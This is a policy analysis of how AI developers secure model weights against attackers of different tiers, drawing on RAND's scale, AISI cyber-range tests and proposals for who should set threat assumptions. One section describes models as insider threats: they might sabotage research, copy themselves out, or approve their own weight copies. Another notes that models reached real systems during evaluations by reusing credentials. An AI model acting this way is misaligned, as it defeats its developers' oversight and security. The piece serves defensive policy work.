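The *Financial Times* reported on 4 December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, citing two unnamed people. Brianna Rosen, who once worked at the White House National Security Council and has examined both companies' security, told the paper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", according to Faisal.

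Anthropic disputed the assessments, saying RAND had carried them out without access to the company's internal systems. Reuters could not independently verify the report. The evidence behind the rating is not public, and Anthropic's denial did not include a different rating.

The head of the nonprofit Palisade Research gave a similar range in a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, guessing that most AI labs were between SL2 and SL3. He had left Anthropic's security team in 2022, so he was partly an outsider by then. Like the 2025 estimate, his guess suggests progress since the talk has been slow. He thought companies' own incentives might be enough to reach SL3, and perhaps SL4 in some cases, but not SL5.

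In Rosen's account, reported by Mehta, stronger security would require companies to isolate their systems from outside networks, tighten control over suppliers and restrict what employees can see. These measures could slow their research, which helps explain the slow progress.

### How a rating and a claim can differ

In its October roadmap, Anthropic repeats its goal of being "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". An outside reviewer puts the company at or just below SL3, which could be consistent with that goal.

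Suppose, for example, that Larkfield has strong defenses against criminals, limits outgoing data and requires two people to approve any employee's request for the weights. But its six server administrators can copy the files without asking anyone, because approval would slow down repairs at night. Larkfield has defined its attackers as Anthropic did for ASL-3, so the administrators are outside its scope, and it can honestly state that it meets its standard. A reviewer using RAND's scale finds that one insider could steal the weights and rates the company below SL3.

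The word "most" also matters because amateurs and criminals outnumber top intelligence services. A company could stop nearly everyone who tries to steal a model and still be vulnerable to the few attackers who could do the most with it. On RAND's scale, a company that stops 99 out of 100 attackers is not at SL4 if the one that succeeds is a routine operation by a leading state.

The two sides may also be rating different things. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) points out that the level applies to the companies, not to individual models. A developer might guard its newest model well but keep an older one on a weaker system, and a single level for the company would hide the difference.

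Reviewers without internal access have to rely on public documents, interviews and what they can see from outside. They might miss a good control and rate the company too low, or miss an unprotected copy of the weights and rate it too high. Anthropic's objection is therefore a reason to trust the rating less, but not to think the true level is higher. The company knows far more about its own systems, but it also has customers and investors to reassure. An independent team with full access could settle much of the disagreement, and RAND's SL3 requires a test by such a team.

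Anthropic and its critics disagree about whether the company has fully reached SL3, but both accept that it cannot reliably stop a capable state. Anthropic had already admitted this in August.

### The record of known thefts

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed case of a state taking model weights up to December 2025. The incidents made public in 2026 involved access to models and software, but no confirmed theft of weights.

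In April 2026 Anthropic learned from an outside tip that contractors at data-labeling companies had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets software use a model, and had used it to reach models outside their assigned work. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, this access was possible for several weeks, and for about two of them it included Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it. Nobody took weights or customer data, or breached its core networks.

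These contractors were low-level insiders of a kind that ASL-3 is meant to cover, although they used the model without copying it. Anthropic responded quickly once it knew, but its own monitoring had not caught them. A two-week theft that prompted no outside tip could have succeeded.

*AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026) reported that in September, people in a bug-hunting program used Anthropic's Claude to break into ChatGPT. Bug hunters look for flaws so that companies can fix them, so this was closer to a test than a theft, but it showed that outsiders could find a way into a leading developer's product.

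The December press coverage likewise warned about what could happen if someone stole a model, without reporting that anyone had. The lack of reported thefts is somewhat reassuring about criminals, who often publish or sell what they take, but much less so about states. The speaker in the Palisade talk compared leaked lists of the US National Security Agency's targets with publicly known attacks, and noted that most of the targets never appeared among them.

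The new laws may not complete the public record of weight thefts. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but the exfiltration of weights counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury. A spy who copied a model and kept it secret would not trigger that duty. The EU's Code is stricter. Its signatories must tell the AI Office about a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, including the exfiltration of weights, within five days of becoming aware of it. But the report goes to the AI Office, not the public, and a company can only report a theft it has noticed.

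## Do the tiers hold when attackers use AI?

RAND describes an OC2 attacker as one capable professional with several weeks and up to $10,000. In 2024 those figures were a fair guide to ability, because difficult attacks needed teams, which cost money. An attacker can now rent or download an AI model that does much of the work of an attack, so one person with $10,000 may be able to do what once took a larger group.

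Suppose a lone professional with such a model is as good at breaking into networks as a ten-person syndicate was in 2024. She still works alone on an OC2 budget, but RAND's scores for OC2 estimate what she could do without the model, and SL2 is based on those scores. Either the OC2 scores have to rise, or she has to count as OC3.

RAND's definitions place an operation in the tier it roughly matches in capability, which is a reason to move an attacker who uses AI up a tier. But they also describe each tier in terms of people and dollars, which is a reason to leave her where she is.

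### Raising the scores or raising the tier

RAND's rule starts protection at the lowest tier that scores above 1, so if AI raises the scores, some protections start at lower security levels. The table applies the rule to five of RAND's attack vectors. The scores with AI are invented for illustration.

| Attack vector | 2024 scores, OC1 to OC5 | Invented scores with AI | Protection starts at |
|---|---|---|---|
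| Exploiting individual zero-days | 1, 2, 4, 5, 5 | 2, 4, 5, 5, 5 | SL1 instead of SL2 |
| Breaking the access system's encryption or authentication | 1, 1, 2, 3, 3 | 1, 2, 3, 3, 3 | SL2 instead of SL3 |
| Tampering with code that the company uses | 1, 2, 4, 5, 5 | 1, 3, 4, 5, 5 | SL2, as before |
| Bribing an employee | 1, 1, 4, 4, 5 | No change | SL3, as before |
| Armed break-in | 1, 1, 1, 2, 4 | No change | SL4, as before |

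In the third row, an OC2 attacker becomes more likely to succeed at tampering with code, but no protection moves because the score was already above 1. Most scores for OC3 and higher are also above 1, so AI could help syndicates and states a great deal without changing the list of measures. To account for this, RAND would have to strengthen the existing measures as well as move them.

If the lone professional moves up to OC3 instead, the security levels stay the same, but more attackers belong to the higher tiers. A company that was content with SL2 would have to aim for SL3, which includes protection against bribery. RAND scores bribery at 4 for OC3, although AI has not made the lone professional any better at bribing people.

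The choice also affects documents that refer to the levels. Google DeepMind recommends level 2 for models that help with cyber attacks. Higher scores would make that recommendation stricter without a change of wording, as long as the company followed the new edition of the scale. If attackers moved up a tier instead, level 2 would require the same protections but stop fewer of the people who might try to steal the model. Higher scores could also drop a developer from SL3 to SL2 without the developer changing anything.

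Raising the scores is the more accurate fix, because hacking and bribery can be adjusted separately. It is also more work, since the scale has 190 scores, one for each of 38 vectors at each of five tiers.

### The Zero Energy test

The best recent evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes a test on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest cyber range. A cyber range is a simulated network that a model attacks on its own, and this one imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI built a weak route into its earlier ranges for the model to find, but not into this one. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design.

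AISI gave the models a goal, administrative control of the research part of the network, and no human help.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |

The times and costs come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. Both medians fit within OC1, which allows one person several days and $1,000. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network were below about 78 percent, twelve successes in a row would happen less than 5 percent of the time. A success rate of about 78 percent or higher is a 4 or a 5 on RAND's scale, where an amateur normally scores 1 or 2.

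Several features of the test made it easier than a real attack:

- No security team was watching or responding, although the network had automated protection.
- AISI had switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use.
- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended.
- The systems lacked recent updates, and one of the security features in Windows was off.

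Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that the network was small, with no cloud services and no real users. That leaves an attacker less to search but also fewer ways in. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the test also could not show whether a model would avoid detection or keep its access.

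The models' goal also limits what these results show about weight security. Taking control of a research network gets an attacker a long way towards the weights, and RAND would probably count it as a success for a single attack vector. But the models did not have to copy terabytes out past a cap on outgoing data.

There is also no time for a human team on Zero Energy, so nobody can tell whether $168 bought the equivalent of an OC2 attacker or an OC3 one. AISI estimated that an expert would need about 20 hours for The Last Ones, but that is an earlier and weaker range, which a model first completed in April 2026. Some press coverage compared GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, just over five hours, with the five months it took to build Zero Energy, but the build time doesn't show how long a human team would take to break in.

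AISI also calls the result a lower bound, because better software around the model, a bigger budget or a human partner might improve it. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the AI security company Irregular, reports that the model scored 100 percent on both simulated network attacks and finding and exploiting software flaws, where GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 94 and 85 percent respectively. On evading detection, Astra scored 52 percent and Sol 51. Astra had no success against fully hardened targets. AISI's test left out evading detection, the skill that hardly improved, so a frontier developer with a good monitoring team is safer than Zero Energy's result alone would suggest.

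### Cheap attempts

Low prices let a single attacker make repeated attempts. At $168 a run, an OC2 budget of $10,000 pays for 59 runs. If each run had an independent 5 percent chance of success, at least one would succeed about 95 percent of the time. A method that would score 1 on a single run would then score 5 for the whole operation. The true figure is lower because the same model tends to get stuck in the same place, but treating a score of 1 as "infeasible" is a bigger mistake than it was in 2024.

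The real attacks the NCSC has seen fit this pattern of more attempts. The agency reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI, but said the attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses and their tools gave them no abilities that a typical attacker lacked before (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). So far, AI seems to have made low-tier attackers faster and more numerous without lifting them into a higher tier. However, the agency can only describe attacks that someone noticed, and the most capable groups are the least likely to be noticed.

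### Models that nobody can monitor

An amateur cannot simply repeat the Zero Energy test, because OpenAI sells GPT-6.2 Astra with safeguards and reserves a more permissive version for approved security users. An attacker who wants a model without supervision will look for an open-weight one instead.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put leading open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones in mid-2026, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On 70 short hacking tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched closed models four months older. On simulated networks it matched one almost seven months older, but AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published in October, reached a similar figure for the newer GLM-5.3 using different benchmarks,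 compiled by the research group Epoch AI. The gap in general ability is smaller. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put it at 93 days for the best open-weight model on 3 December.

If the cyber gap stays at 4 to 7 months, an open-weight model could match GPT-6.2 Astra between March and June 2027. AISI warns that its estimate does not predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that closed models made from April onward. But AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it may have underestimated them. Such rankings are also fragile. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reported that only one model broke all the way into a live network, until the testers added cheap software that closed the gap.

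Attackers in the lowest tiers can already afford open-weight models. AISI estimated that a long run on a simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker model, compared with about $85 for the closed models in the comparison. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser for roughly $1,000 each. The attacks exploited flaws that the developers had already fixed but whose fixes had not yet reached users, so they were not zero-days. But for $10,000, RAND's lowest price for a zero-day, an OC2 attacker could have paid for about ten of them.

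### Attacks that AI helps less

Twelve of RAND's attack vectors involve physical access or human intelligence, and a model cannot climb a fence or meet an engineer in person. AI may help an intelligence service choose whom to approach or write a convincing job application, but a person still has to make the approach or show up for work. Some physical defenses, such as digital locks and cameras, are exceptions because they run on software that a model could attack.

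AI probably helps with supply chain attacks that tamper with a supplier's code, because these are mostly hacking. Tampering with a chip or a server before delivery still requires a person with access to the factory or the truck.

AI therefore narrows the gaps between tiers unevenly. A lone professional may approach a syndicate's hacking skill but remain far from a state's ability to place agents and intercept deliveries. Much of what SL4 and SL5 add, such as guards, shielded rooms and staff vetting, would still belong at those levels.

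### Defenders use the same models

RAND's scores assume that the victim uses widely available security measures, which now include AI. If attackers and defenders improve equally, a score can stay the same even though both are far more capable than in 2024.

There is some evidence that defenders are keeping up. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin (2026) quotes Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, as saying that big suppliers now fix hundreds of flaws in one update and that the Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand in a month. Each fix helps only the companies that install it. Horne worried most about old weaknesses that organizations had tolerated for years and attackers could now find at scale.

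*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders. This is plausible because an attacker loses little if a model crashes a server, while a security team that lets a model shut down machines may stop its own company's work.

Frontier developers are better placed than most defenders because they have their newest models before anyone else does. AISI describes the lag of open-weight models as preparation time, and a developer can use its own model during those months to find vulnerabilities in its network. The advantage is smaller against a state, which may have strong models of its own or steal one.

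### The model as an insider

Thiergart and colleagues name a developer's own models as a distinct kind of insider threat, since misaligned or compromised models might sabotage research or copy themselves out. Their draft has no measures aimed specifically at this threat, though they expect defenses against states to address much of it. For example, the cap on outgoing data slows any thief. Background checks and interviews do nothing against a model, and a rule that two people must approve any copy of the weights fails if the company lets a second instance of the model do the approving. The tiers don't account for such an insider either, since it needs no budget, can run as thousands of copies, and may already hold credentials that an outsider would have to steal. The setup error in the Zero Energy test makes the result less informative about outsiders but more relevant to this threat, because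 the models in effect started with a foothold inside the network.

AI models have already reached real systems during security evaluations. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta did so, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. OpenAI monitors everything GPT-6 Astra does, including its written reasoning, and requires an alignment evaluation before staff can use a model internally. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and experts ranked developing threat models for AI attacks on a company's own infrastructure among the ten most cost-effective projects in the field. Some of the paper's contributors work for Irregular, which sells security assessments and could profit from that advice.

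### How often to redo the scores

GPT-5.6 Sol came out in July 2026 and failed every attempt at Zero Energy. In November GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time. A score based on the July model would have been badly wrong four months later. AISI has found that the length of the hacking tasks models can complete on their own doubles every few months, and that the doubling time is shrinking. If each doubling took four months, the length would grow eightfold in a year and about 23-fold in 18 months, so the review cycle that the IAEA suggests for a DBT would be too slow. AISI cautions that task length predicts performance inexactly, and scores for evading detection have stayed flat, so skills do not all improve together.

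RAND could review some vectors more often than others. Yearly reviews might be enough for bribery and armed break-ins. Hacking vectors need a review at least every four months or so, or whenever a frontier model passes a test that earlier models failed. Open-weight models lag behind frontier models, so today's frontier results also give some warning for the lower tiers, as a rough guide to what an amateur could run unmonitored next spring.

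RAND left zero-day discovery off its 2024 list of fast-changing attack vectors, but it now belongs there. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if, among other things, it can find and exploit zero-days in many hardened systems without human help. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra that rating because of its attack skills.

Tests could replace some of the expert opinion. An evaluator could give a model $1,000 or $10,000 of computing power, have it attack networks built to SL1, SL2 and SL3 with a security team on duty, and record how often it succeeded. Estimates of what OC1 and OC2 attackers can do by hacking would then rest on measurements, though the tests would need repeating for each new model.

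Even prompt rescoring would not help a company that needs years to build the defenses the scores require. AISI expected Zero Energy to stay difficult for some time, and it has repeatedly raised its forecasts this year. A developer that orders chips or designs a data center for 2029 has to prepare for that year's scores, which nobody can know yet. It would be prudent to assume that every hacking score below 5 will rise by at least one.

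## Who should set the threat assumptions for AI developers?

Five kinds of body could choose the attacker that an AI developer has to prepare for, and the table compares them.

| Candidate | Access to intelligence | Likely bias | Technical knowledge | Legal authority | Speed | Answers to the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Its own logs and incidents | Attacker too weak | Best on its own systems | Over itself only | Days | Barely |
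| Industry or nonprofit body | What members share | Too weak, if members pay for the result | Good | None | Months | Barely |
| Regulator or standards agency | Through other agencies | Either way | Depends on its budget | Strong, if lawmakers grant it | Often years | Best of the five |
| Intelligence and defense agencies | Best | Too strong, with a blind spot for themselves | Best on attackers | Little over private companies | Days, for a warning | Poorly, because of secrecy |
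| International body | What states volunteer | Whatever all members accept | Fair | What states grant | Years | Indirectly |

Deciding which attackers AI developers should defend against is a separate job from writing or inspecting security measures. Most current proposals are about safeguards and testing, so they often leave open who would make that decision.

### Leaving it to the developers

A company's security team knows where the weights are and which employees can copy them, and can change its threat assumptions in an afternoon. Mitch and colleagues add that many frontier developers have the money and expertise to protect themselves without government help.

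AI developers are also likely to underinvest in security because they do not bear the full cost of a breach, according to *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. RAND warns of a separate problem, that threat assumptions may reflect one security team's idiosyncratic view. That problem would remain even if every company spent generously.

OpenAI had a significant breach in 2023. According to IAPS, the company did not notify the authorities because it judged that the attacker was acting alone, with no link to a foreign government. That judgment may have been right, but OpenAI made it without asking the intelligence services, whose job includes finding out whether hackers work for foreign states.

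The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and Public Citizen, which took the NRC to court over its DBT, signed a letter in September urging Senate leaders to have the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards. Anne Neuberger said in December that the labs should be required to do a lot more, which suggests that she also supports government requirements.

OpenAI and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, both want governments to regulate frontier developers. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to require these developers to secure the systems they control, but that requirement means little until somebody specifies which attackers the systems must withstand. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, and would let the government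 block risky training.

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". In September, experts and former government evaluators similarly told the Associated Press that Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to want to set the terms of their own safety protocols (PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026)).

The charge that leading developers would use threat assumptions against their rivals is partly testable. A company trying to do this would ask for rules requiring protection against an attacker that it can already stop and its rivals can't. If the law required protection against criminal syndicates (SL3), the largest developers would be close to complying, while a newcomer might be years away. If it required protection against state operations (SL4), Anthropic would also fail, by its own account. A proposal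 from a leading developer therefore deserves more suspicion if it stops at SL3 than if it goes on to SL4.

### Industry and nonprofit bodies

RAND, a nonprofit, wrote the scale that most people now use, and the SL5 Task Force brings together engineers from competing developers. Such groups can publish quickly and understand what is practical. The other industries that Mitch and colleagues studied give reason to doubt that these groups could also choose which attacker developers should defend against.

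A review of seven US security regimes found that industry-led ones arose where one careless member could hurt the rest. Card companies and banks wrote a common standard because fraud at one merchant cost all of them money. The government took the lead where the harm would fall mainly on outsiders, as with chemical plants and reactors. The theft of model weights is closer to this second case, because most of the harm would fall on people outside the company.

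An industry body also has trouble making members comply. For years, the standards set by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), the power industry's standards group, were voluntary, and some utilities did not fully follow them. NERC asked for legal powers and got them in 2005. A later federal review found that its standards still did not fully cover recognized good practice in cybersecurity.

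### A regulator or standards agency

A regulator can compel companies to comply, and the public can challenge its decisions through lawmakers and the courts. Mitch and colleagues outlined four options for AI, one of which would create a new institute in the US Department of Commerce to enforce security standards. They rated the options as follows.

| Option | Level of security | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on industry |
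|---|---|---|---|
| Standards that the government enforces | High | High | High |
| Security as a condition of selling to the government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

These ratings are judgments. Few regimes publish data on how secure their members are, so the study could not establish which approach works best. Of the four options, only the enforced standards explicitly aim to protect against states.

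Regulators are often slow, though. The Department of Homeland Security went more than a decade without revising its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants, and the legal authority for the whole program expired in 2023. The health department at one point had 60 investigators to enforce data security at more than a million organizations. Inspection would be much easier for an AI regulator, because there are only a handful of frontier developers.

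The US has an agency with some of the right expertise, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST. According to IAPS, the federal government's knowledge of frontier AI is concentrated at CAISI, but the agency lacks the legal authority and money for its mission. IAPS wants Congress to establish CAISI in law and give it at least $84 million a year. For data centers, IAPS proposes that NIST write a security standard in phases with CAISI, the defense and homeland security departments, the National Security Agency (NSA) and industry. The standard would begin with current best practice and work up to protection against sophisticated states.

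Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Invisible Backbone* suggests that the president designate AI as critical infrastructure, which would give it a lead agency and channels for sharing threat information. Congress would then authorize the executive branch to set security baselines. The second step matters more for threat assumptions, because without the power to set baselines, the lead agency could only advise companies about attackers.

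In September 2026, Senate negotiators were discussing something less specific. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would also let Washington block unsafe models and override state AI laws. The following month, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, released a framework that gives the federal government a role in testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

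The word "reasonable" caused the NRC a lot of trouble. A duty to take reasonable steps lets a company choose which attackers to prepare for, since locking the doors is reasonable if the company expects burglars. That choice stands until an official or a judge disagrees, which might happen only after a theft.

There is also a dispute about state laws. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, argued that a federal framework must replace state rules because a patchwork is costly and confusing. The groups that signed the September letter want a federal minimum that states can exceed. Londono has the better case on threat assumptions, since California has no foreign intelligence service and no obvious way to judge what other countries' services intend. But that doesn't justify abolishing state laws on matters such as incident reporting.

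A law alone would not supply the expertise. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of a proposed federal framework, points out that the framework's main requirements depend on evaluation methods and certified assessors that do not exist yet and would take several years to build. Britain has gaps as well. Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists ten in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), starting with the need to define harms and acceptable risks. Another is the lack of legal powers to get access to models.

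### Intelligence and defense agencies

Intelligence agencies know the most about the attackers that developers worry about most. An IAPS memo proposes that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence become the federal hub for information about AI risks. It also proposes that the NSA extend its existing partnerships to frontier developers, who could choose to receive its help detecting threats. Brianna Rosen, one of the memo's two writers, has examined security at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

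An agency whose job is to identify threats has good reason to err on the side of assuming a strong attacker, because it takes the blame for an unexpected attack but doesn't pay for the guards. It might also leave out spies from a company's own government, who are unlikely to list themselves as a threat. RAND noted that a company has little protection from them.

Agencies that buy AI models have a further conflict of interest, because they may want a developer to finish a new model quickly even if better security would delay it. IAPS points out that foreign hackers frequently breach even high-security government systems, so these agencies' security advice may not be good.

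Secrecy is the most serious objection to a government threat statement. In 2026 the White House shared the outline of a framework for reviewing frontier models with a few technology companies without publishing the details, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Two nonprofits, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, led a letter asking for the terms, and Protect Democracy reportedly sued to get them. A secret threat statement would cause the same dispute unless the government published something alongside it.

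### Hazard levels need an attacker too

An unsigned policy paper, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), proposes that NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories, and the defense, intelligence and health agencies jointly set hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards for each level, and publish them within six months. Federal examiners based inside the companies would check that the safeguards match the risk and protect the model from theft.

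The paper bases its approach on how the US government categorizes nuclear facilities and dangerous germs. Those categories reflect how much harm a theft could do, but not who might attempt it. US nuclear sites have both a category for their material and a DBT that describes the attackers. Two developers with models at the same hazard level might need different protection if a foreign intelligence service had already broken into one developer's supplier. The agencies would therefore still have to specify which attackers developers at each level must defend against, and RAND's tiers would be a convenient starting point.

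### An international body

If an international body set a common threat assumption, competitors abroad would face the same security costs, which would ease the problem that keeps Anthropic from promising SL4 alone. But the strongest attackers on AI developers are states, which would also be members of the body. Governments would be unlikely to share what they know about another member's hackers or vote for a threat statement that described their own hackers.

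The IAEA avoids this problem by publishing only a method and letting each state decide which attackers to plan for. An AI body could do the same, perhaps starting from RAND's attacker tiers so that "OC4" meant the same thing across countries.

Even that would take some negotiation, because countries are already writing their own scales. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, includes principles for grading AI risks.

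### A divided arrangement

The strengths in the table fall in different places. Intelligence agencies know the attackers, developers know the systems, and a regulator can compel and explain. The nuclear pattern uses all of them, and an AI version for Larkfield could work like this:

1. The intelligence agencies assess who might attack frontier developers and share the result with the regulator.
2. The regulator decides which attackers the developers must stop, how reliably they must stop them, and which ones it will leave to the state. It records its reasons.
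3. It gives a classified threat statement to a few cleared people at each developer and publishes a summary.
4. Larkfield designs its protection, and the regulator reviews the plan.
5. A government team plays the attackers in the statement and tries to steal the weights.

The classified and public texts would differ mainly in detail.

| Subject | Classified statement | Public summary |
|---|---|---|
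| State attackers | A service with 40 people and $8 million, and the supplier it has broken into | Theft and sabotage by operations up to OC4 |
| Criminals | The gang's methods and recent victims | Syndicates up to OC3 |
| Insiders | Signs that a service is recruiting engineers | Any single employee, including administrators |
| Required result | Attack scenarios and pass marks | The share of test attacks that a developer must defeat |
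| Excluded attackers | Names and reasons | How many, and the general grounds |

The summary would tell foreign spies little, because they can assume that a developer defends itself against states. The public could still use it to object if, for example, the regulator left out administrators, as Anthropic did for ASL-3. The list should include sabotage, because a War on the Rocks commentary described cheap ways to disable a data center.

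The regulator cannot skip the test in the last step, because Mitch and colleagues found that self-assessment alone does not work. The US Defense Department once let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity, and audits in 2019 found that some lacked multifactor authentication, which RAND puts at SL1. Outside testing can also fail. Independent researchers found that some of the payment card industry's approved scanners missed known weaknesses, so merchants could be certified despite serious flaws.

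Updating the threat assumptions quickly would be harder. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* calls for institutions that can update standards over time, and the hacking scores need a review every few months. The regulator could revise the classified scenarios after each big jump in capability and reconsider the public tier once a year. The NRC does something similar, which its critics called secret rulemaking. An auditor with clearance could compare the two texts and report whether the classified one had drifted from the public one. GAO's 2006 review of the NRC shows that auditors can do this without revealing the details.

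Classification could also keep the statement from engineers who build the defenses, because they may be foreign citizens who cannot get a clearance, or may not want one. If only five people at Larkfield can read the statement, they have to turn it into instructions that make sense to colleagues who don't know the reason for them. The regulator should therefore classify as little as possible, perhaps only the named groups, suppliers and sources.

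### What the state could take over

Soldiers or police cannot respond to the silent copying of model weights as they would to an armed raid, so the state has to do most of its work before or after the theft.

Before a theft, the state can warn a developer that a foreign intelligence service has targeted it, check job applicants against secret records, and arrest or expel agents. It can also run the national SL5 program that Nevo proposed in an essay for the Institute for Progress. If the assessment shows that nobody can protect a planned model well enough, the government could forbid the company to train it, which is a drastic form of taking over but the only one that leaves no weights to steal.

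The state can help during a theft only if it has time to respond. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025), which draws partly on nuclear power, would have AI companies promptly notify a government agency, which would then take steps to contain the incident. An agency that needed a day to get a team to Larkfield would arrive long after the 4.4-hour theft in the earlier scenario ended. If a slower connection stretched the theft to weeks, the team would have a chance to stop it. A cap on outgoing data slows the theft and so gives the government time to act.

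After a theft, the state can retaliate with sanctions or by disrupting the thief's computers, if it can identify the thief. It can also limit the damage, as the NRC does by requiring plants to plan for large fires. If Larkfield's model is good at finding software flaws, the government can help hospitals and power companies use it to fix theirs before the thief attacks. IAPS thinks that giving defenders early access to a powerful model, as Anthropic did with Mythos, helps only if they also get threat information quickly enough to act on it. Defenders would lose that time if a developer noticed a theft and didn't report it, so the arrangement has to require developers to report stolen weights immediately.

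The state could go further and move the most dangerous weights into its own facility, which would put the people with the best intelligence about attackers in charge of security. But this would also create the two chains of command that the NRC wanted to avoid at reactors, and it would give one government direct control of a very capable model. The public might reasonably see that control as a bigger threat than theft by some of the attackers.

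### Who pays

Nuclear operators pay for protection up to the DBT, and the same rule seems fair for AI companies, which profit from the models and create the risk. If taxpayers covered the cost, a company would have less reason to consider security when deciding what to build.

The state would pay for intelligence and for research that no single company would fund. IAPS wants government funding for neglected problems such as hardening AI chips against attackers who measure their electrical emissions. These are public costs anyway, because every developer benefits from the results.

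However, this split gives developers a reason to argue for a low threshold, since they don't have to pay for defenses against attackers left out of the DBT. The regulator could weaken that incentive by charging developers a fee for the state's work on attackers above the threshold. A developer that persuaded the regulator to leave out foreign intelligence services would then pay for part of the state's defense against them.

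Both the fee and the security would be expensive for a small developer. Mitch and colleagues warn that strict standards can keep small companies out of a market. If the rules depend on what a model can do, a small company with an ordinary model would not have to pay the fee or meet the security standard. One with a model as dangerous as Larkfield's would have to meet the same standard as Larkfield, because a company's small size does not make its model less attractive to thieves.

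### Developers in other countries

A government can impose its DBT only on companies within its reach, but weights stolen from a foreign developer are just as useful to a thief. Governments have some leverage abroad, as when the EU applies its AI Act to American developers that want to sell there. IAPS notes that a security standard for data centers would let governments set conditions for buying AI services and exporting equipment, so a foreign site might have to meet the standard to get American chips.

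This matters for domestic companies too, because energy and permit problems at home are likely to push many new data centers outside the West. Larkfield might train a model at home and run it in a country whose intelligence service wants a copy. The police who would normally respond to a break-in there might be working with the intruders. The authority would have to write a separate statement for each host country or forbid Larkfield from keeping its best weights there.

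Sharing the classified statement would be easiest with allies. A developer in a friendly country could get it through its own government, while developers elsewhere would have only the public summary. Rival states would write their own statements, listing each other's agencies as the most capable attackers. A Chinese developer using the same method would presumably treat the NSA as its OC5 attacker, much as American developers treat China's intelligence services. Rivals could use the same scale without agreeing on anything else, and they would all be safer if none could steal another's most dangerous models.

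No threat statement applies to a developer that publishes its weights. If a foreign company released a model as capable as Larkfield's, there would be little left to protect, and the regulator would have to decide whether to lower Larkfield's requirement. Open-weight models follow closed ones closely enough that the regulator could expect to make that decision often, at least for older models. It should not lower the requirement until the open model matches the protected one in the dangerous skills, because two models with similar average scores can differ widely in hacking or biology.
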